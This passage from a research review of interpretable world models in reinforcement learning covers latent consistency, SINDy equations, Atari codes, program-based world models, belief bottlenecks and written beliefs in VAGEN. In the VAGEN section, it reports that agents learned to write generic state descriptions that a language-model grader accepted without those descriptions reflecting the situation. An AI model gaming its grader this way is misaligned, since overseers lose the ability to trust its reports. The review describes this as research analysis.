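| Reward, Reacher | 792 | 744 | 69 | 570 | 895 |
| Reward, CartPole | 899 | 894 | 171 | 221 | 232 |

LeWM has the highest consistency, but its rollouts are useless. Consistency compares only encoders, so a high score means that training reliably produces the same representation, not that the model can predict with it.

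LeWM's LRC of zero depends partly on the training data. The Reacher model in the table learned from the dataset published with LeWM. When the researchers trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, its LRC rose to 95.2%, but its reward was only 21. LeWM had also predicted well in the earlier CartPole tests, which used different training data and shorter steps.

Training on long rollouts accounts for much of world2vec's improvement. In the SIGReg version, lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 20 steps raised LRC on CartPole from 0% to 86.4%. The velocity field mattered most in the contrastive version. With 32 latent coordinates, LRC was 94.3% with the velocity field and 50.9% with a network that predicted the next latent state directly. With SIGReg, the figures were 92.4% and 90.0%.

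World2vec's failure on CartPole shows that a model can be consistent and predict its own latent states well while omitting much of the environment state. The SIGReg version had a consistency of 97.4% and an LRC of 94.1%, but a probe could decode the true state with an R² of only 39%. The contrastive version also failed, despite an R² of 80%, so missing information may not be the only cause. The models solved CartPole, with rewards of about 700 to 850, when the researchers replaced the images with a nonlinear mixture of positions and angles. Learning from images therefore seems to be the main obstacle.

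The models' rewards are not directly comparable. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 received rewards and learned from up to a million steps of their own behaviour, while World2vec learned from random behaviour and its planner needed images of the goal.

### Equations from a library of terms

A velocity field is easier to interpret than a next-state prediction only if someone can read the function that produces it. In the models above, that function is another neural network. The researchers therefore also tried SINDy, an established method that builds equations from a fixed library of terms:

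ż = Ξ θ(z)

Here ż is the latent state's rate of change, θ(z) is the list of terms and Ξ is a matrix of learned coefficients. With two latent coordinates and terms up to the second degree, θ(z) contains 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and z₂². A penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, and the terms that remain form the equations.

If the latent coordinates are the position and velocity of a coasting cart, the equations are ż₁ = z₂ and ż₂ = 0, and the second shows that the velocity is constant. If the coordinates are instead the sum and difference of position and velocity, ż₁ and ż₂ both equal ½z₁ − ½z₂. These equations are equally correct, but the constant velocity is harder to see.

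The researchers tested the method on 71 chaotic systems without actions. A nonlinear network scrambled each system's variables into 50 numbers, which the encoder had to unscramble. SINDy did about as well as a neural network at recovering the states and predicting their changes. Random disturbances to the systems helped because they made the variables vary in every direction. With SINDy, the median R² for recovering the true variables through an affine map rose from about 0.7 without disturbances to 0.97 with the strongest ones.

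The evidence for the equations themselves is weaker. The paper gives them for one system, which the researchers chose from the ten with the best rollouts because its coefficients agreed most closely across training runs. They used the true states to convert the equations into the original coordinates, and dropped small coefficients. This conversion is impossible in an environment whose state is unknown, so a reader would have to work out what each latent coordinate represents. The choice of library also limits what the equations can express. A library of polynomials cannot exactly express the sine of a pole's angle unless a latent coordinate already stores it.

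### Discrete codes and object slots

Some designs divide the latent state into pieces in the hope that each piece will represent one thing. The Atari world model IRIS, for example, describes each image with a list of 16 codes. If each code always meant the same thing, such as a ball in a certain place, a researcher could compile a dictionary of codes.

In the bachelor's thesis *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) examined this possibility in four Atari games by changing single codes and observing how the decoder's image changed. In Breakout, one code affected both the paddle and the ball, and its effect varied with the other codes in the image. Moving an object usually required changes to several codes. The decoder also drew plausible Breakout scenes from codes that never appeared in the recorded games, so much of the picture must come from the decoder's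 weights.

A dictionary of single codes would therefore be unreliable, even though Zhang's probes could read the ball's position from IRIS fairly well. Lu's evidence comes mostly from inspecting examples. Two methods for finding which of the 16 positions in the list encode the ball gave conflicting answers. One selected positions 12 to 15, and the other selected position 8. Lu considers the first method less reliable.

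Slot attention divides a scene by object. It represents an image as several vectors, called slots, and learns without labels to assign each object to a slot. An investigator can then look for information about an object, such as a ball, in that object's slot. But a slot is still a vector of activations, so the object's position, speed and colour may be mixed within it. Lu describes later versions of slot attention that researchers have applied to Atari games and robotic manipulation.

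### World models written as programs

A program can state the dynamics in a form that people already know how to read. A language model might write this one for a cart on a track:

```
def step(x, v, push):
    v = v + dt * (k * push - c * v)
    x = x + dt * v
    return x, v
```

x is the position, v is the velocity, dt is the length of a time step, and k and c are constants. A reader can see that friction slows the cart and that the cart's position doesn't affect its acceleration. If a planner makes predictions using only this program, a reader can find every prediction rule it uses.

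*Schema* (2026) describes several systems with readable models. WorldCoder, from 2024, writes Python functions for transitions and rewards and revises them to fit the agent's experience. Schema's own agent also stores what it learns by revising a program, while the weights of its language model stay fixed. People can inspect and replay each revision to see when and how the agent's model of the environment changed.

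Language models are better at proposing the form of a law than at estimating its constants, so in *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) a language model writes possible forms of the transition law and numerical optimisation fits the constants to data. In the program above, fitting k could correct a push that is too weak, but no choice of k or c could add the effect of a swinging pole on the cart. *VisualPatchWorld*'s planner uses the fitted program to predict the outcomes of possible action sequences. Without hand-written physics code, the method raised performance from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT, a block-pushing task, and from 88.5% to 98.9% on Reacher.

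One drawback is that each environment needs its own program, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, points out. Writing, refining and running the programs repeatedly can also take a lot of computation, according to another survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). An agent that sees images also needs a way to turn them into variables such as x and v, and the network that does this may be as hard to read as any other encoder.

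A readable program can still be wrong, especially about situations missing from the data, but its mistakes are easier to find. The program may also leave out things the language model has learned about the environment.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a coding agent the environment's source code, which the paper calls a readable world model, so the agent doesn't have to learn the dynamics. The agent studies the code and writes a policy as another program. This world model is accurate because the developers supplied it, so reading it reveals nothing about what the agent has learned.

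### Belief bottlenecks

When an agent cannot see the whole state, it needs to track how likely each possible state is. This probability distribution is called a belief. In a classic test, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is sometimes wrong.

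Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 70% of the time. After it hears the tiger on the left once, the probability that the tiger is there is 70%. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If it instead hears the tiger once on each side, the probability returns to 50%. This probability is all the agent needs from its past observations. An agent that remembers every sound in order can act just as well, but its memory is harder to interpret because many different memory states correspond to the same belief.

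In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents store something closer to the belief. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can use its memory to adapt to a new one. In their design, a recurrent network feeds a small layer, the bottleneck, whose output is the policy's only input. The recurrent network and the bottleneck learn only by predicting the next observation and reward. The comparison agent has the same layers without the prediction part, and learns only from reward.

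The researchers chose tasks for which they could calculate the optimal belief. To compare it with each agent's internal state, they trained one network to convert the agent's states into beliefs and another to do the reverse. For each direction, they measured how accurate the conversion was and how much the return changed when the converted states replaced the originals.

Converting an agent's states into beliefs is similar to using a nonlinear probe, and can mislead on its own. In one task, beliefs could be read accurately from an untrained recurrent network, because its activations retained a jumbled record of past observations. Converting beliefs into states is a stricter test. It fails if the agent has several states for the same belief, since the belief doesn't determine which one to produce.

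Both kinds of agent earned nearly optimal returns on most tasks, but the bottlenecks trained on prediction matched the optimal beliefs more closely. Only the agents trained on prediction learned the optimal policy in two of the hardest tasks. One was a version of the tiger test in which the tiger moves and listening is less reliable. In the other, the agent chooses among 11 options: one of the first ten gives 5 points, the other nine give 1, and the last gives a small reward that reveals which option is best. The comparison agent learned to try the last option first but did not use the information consistently.

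The better representation may also help agents adapt. When Kuo and colleagues made listening more reliable than it had been in training, the agents trained on prediction averaged a return of −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the others.

A person still needs a trained conversion to read the bottleneck, because its values are not labelled probabilities. The comparison in both directions also requires the optimal belief, which researchers can calculate only for fairly simple tasks. The same design might produce a belief-like state in a larger environment, but this test could not confirm it.

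### Beliefs written in words

Language agents can write down their beliefs in readable text. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and produces text. On each turn, the agent describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then gives its action. The researchers compared this format with simpler ones on five tasks, including Sokoban and control of a robot arm, with scores from 0 to 1.

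| What the agent writes before acting | Average of five tasks | Sokoban | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Current state and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning and prediction | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Current state, reasoning and prediction | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Agents that wrote both the state and the prediction had the best average, but in Sokoban, agents that wrote nothing did almost as well. Anything those agents had learned about the boxes and walls was in their weights and activations, so reading their output would not reveal it.

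The wording can also be vague. In one of the paper's examples, the written description places a box to the right of the player, but the coordinates show that it is also one row down. Requiring coordinates made the beliefs more precise but lowered the Sokoban score from 0.61 to 0.28, perhaps because the model was poor at reading exact positions from images. On the robot arm, where the prompt listed the objects' positions, coordinates did slightly better than ordinary sentences.

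Wang and colleagues then rewarded the agent for accurate descriptions and predictions, using a language model to help compare them with the true states. These rewards, combined with a method for assigning credit to individual turns, raised the average score to 0.82 and the Sokoban score to 0.79. In some cases, however, agents learned to write generic descriptions that the language model accepted but that did not necessarily reflect the particular situation, so a high reward for descriptions does not prove that the agent has worked out the state.

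Even an accurate description may have little influence on the action that follows it. Che and colleagues' agents improved even after learning to predict the wrong observations, so better performance from writing predictions does not show that an agent uses their content. A more direct test would be to edit the written state, for example by changing which square a box is on, and see whether the agent changes its action to match.
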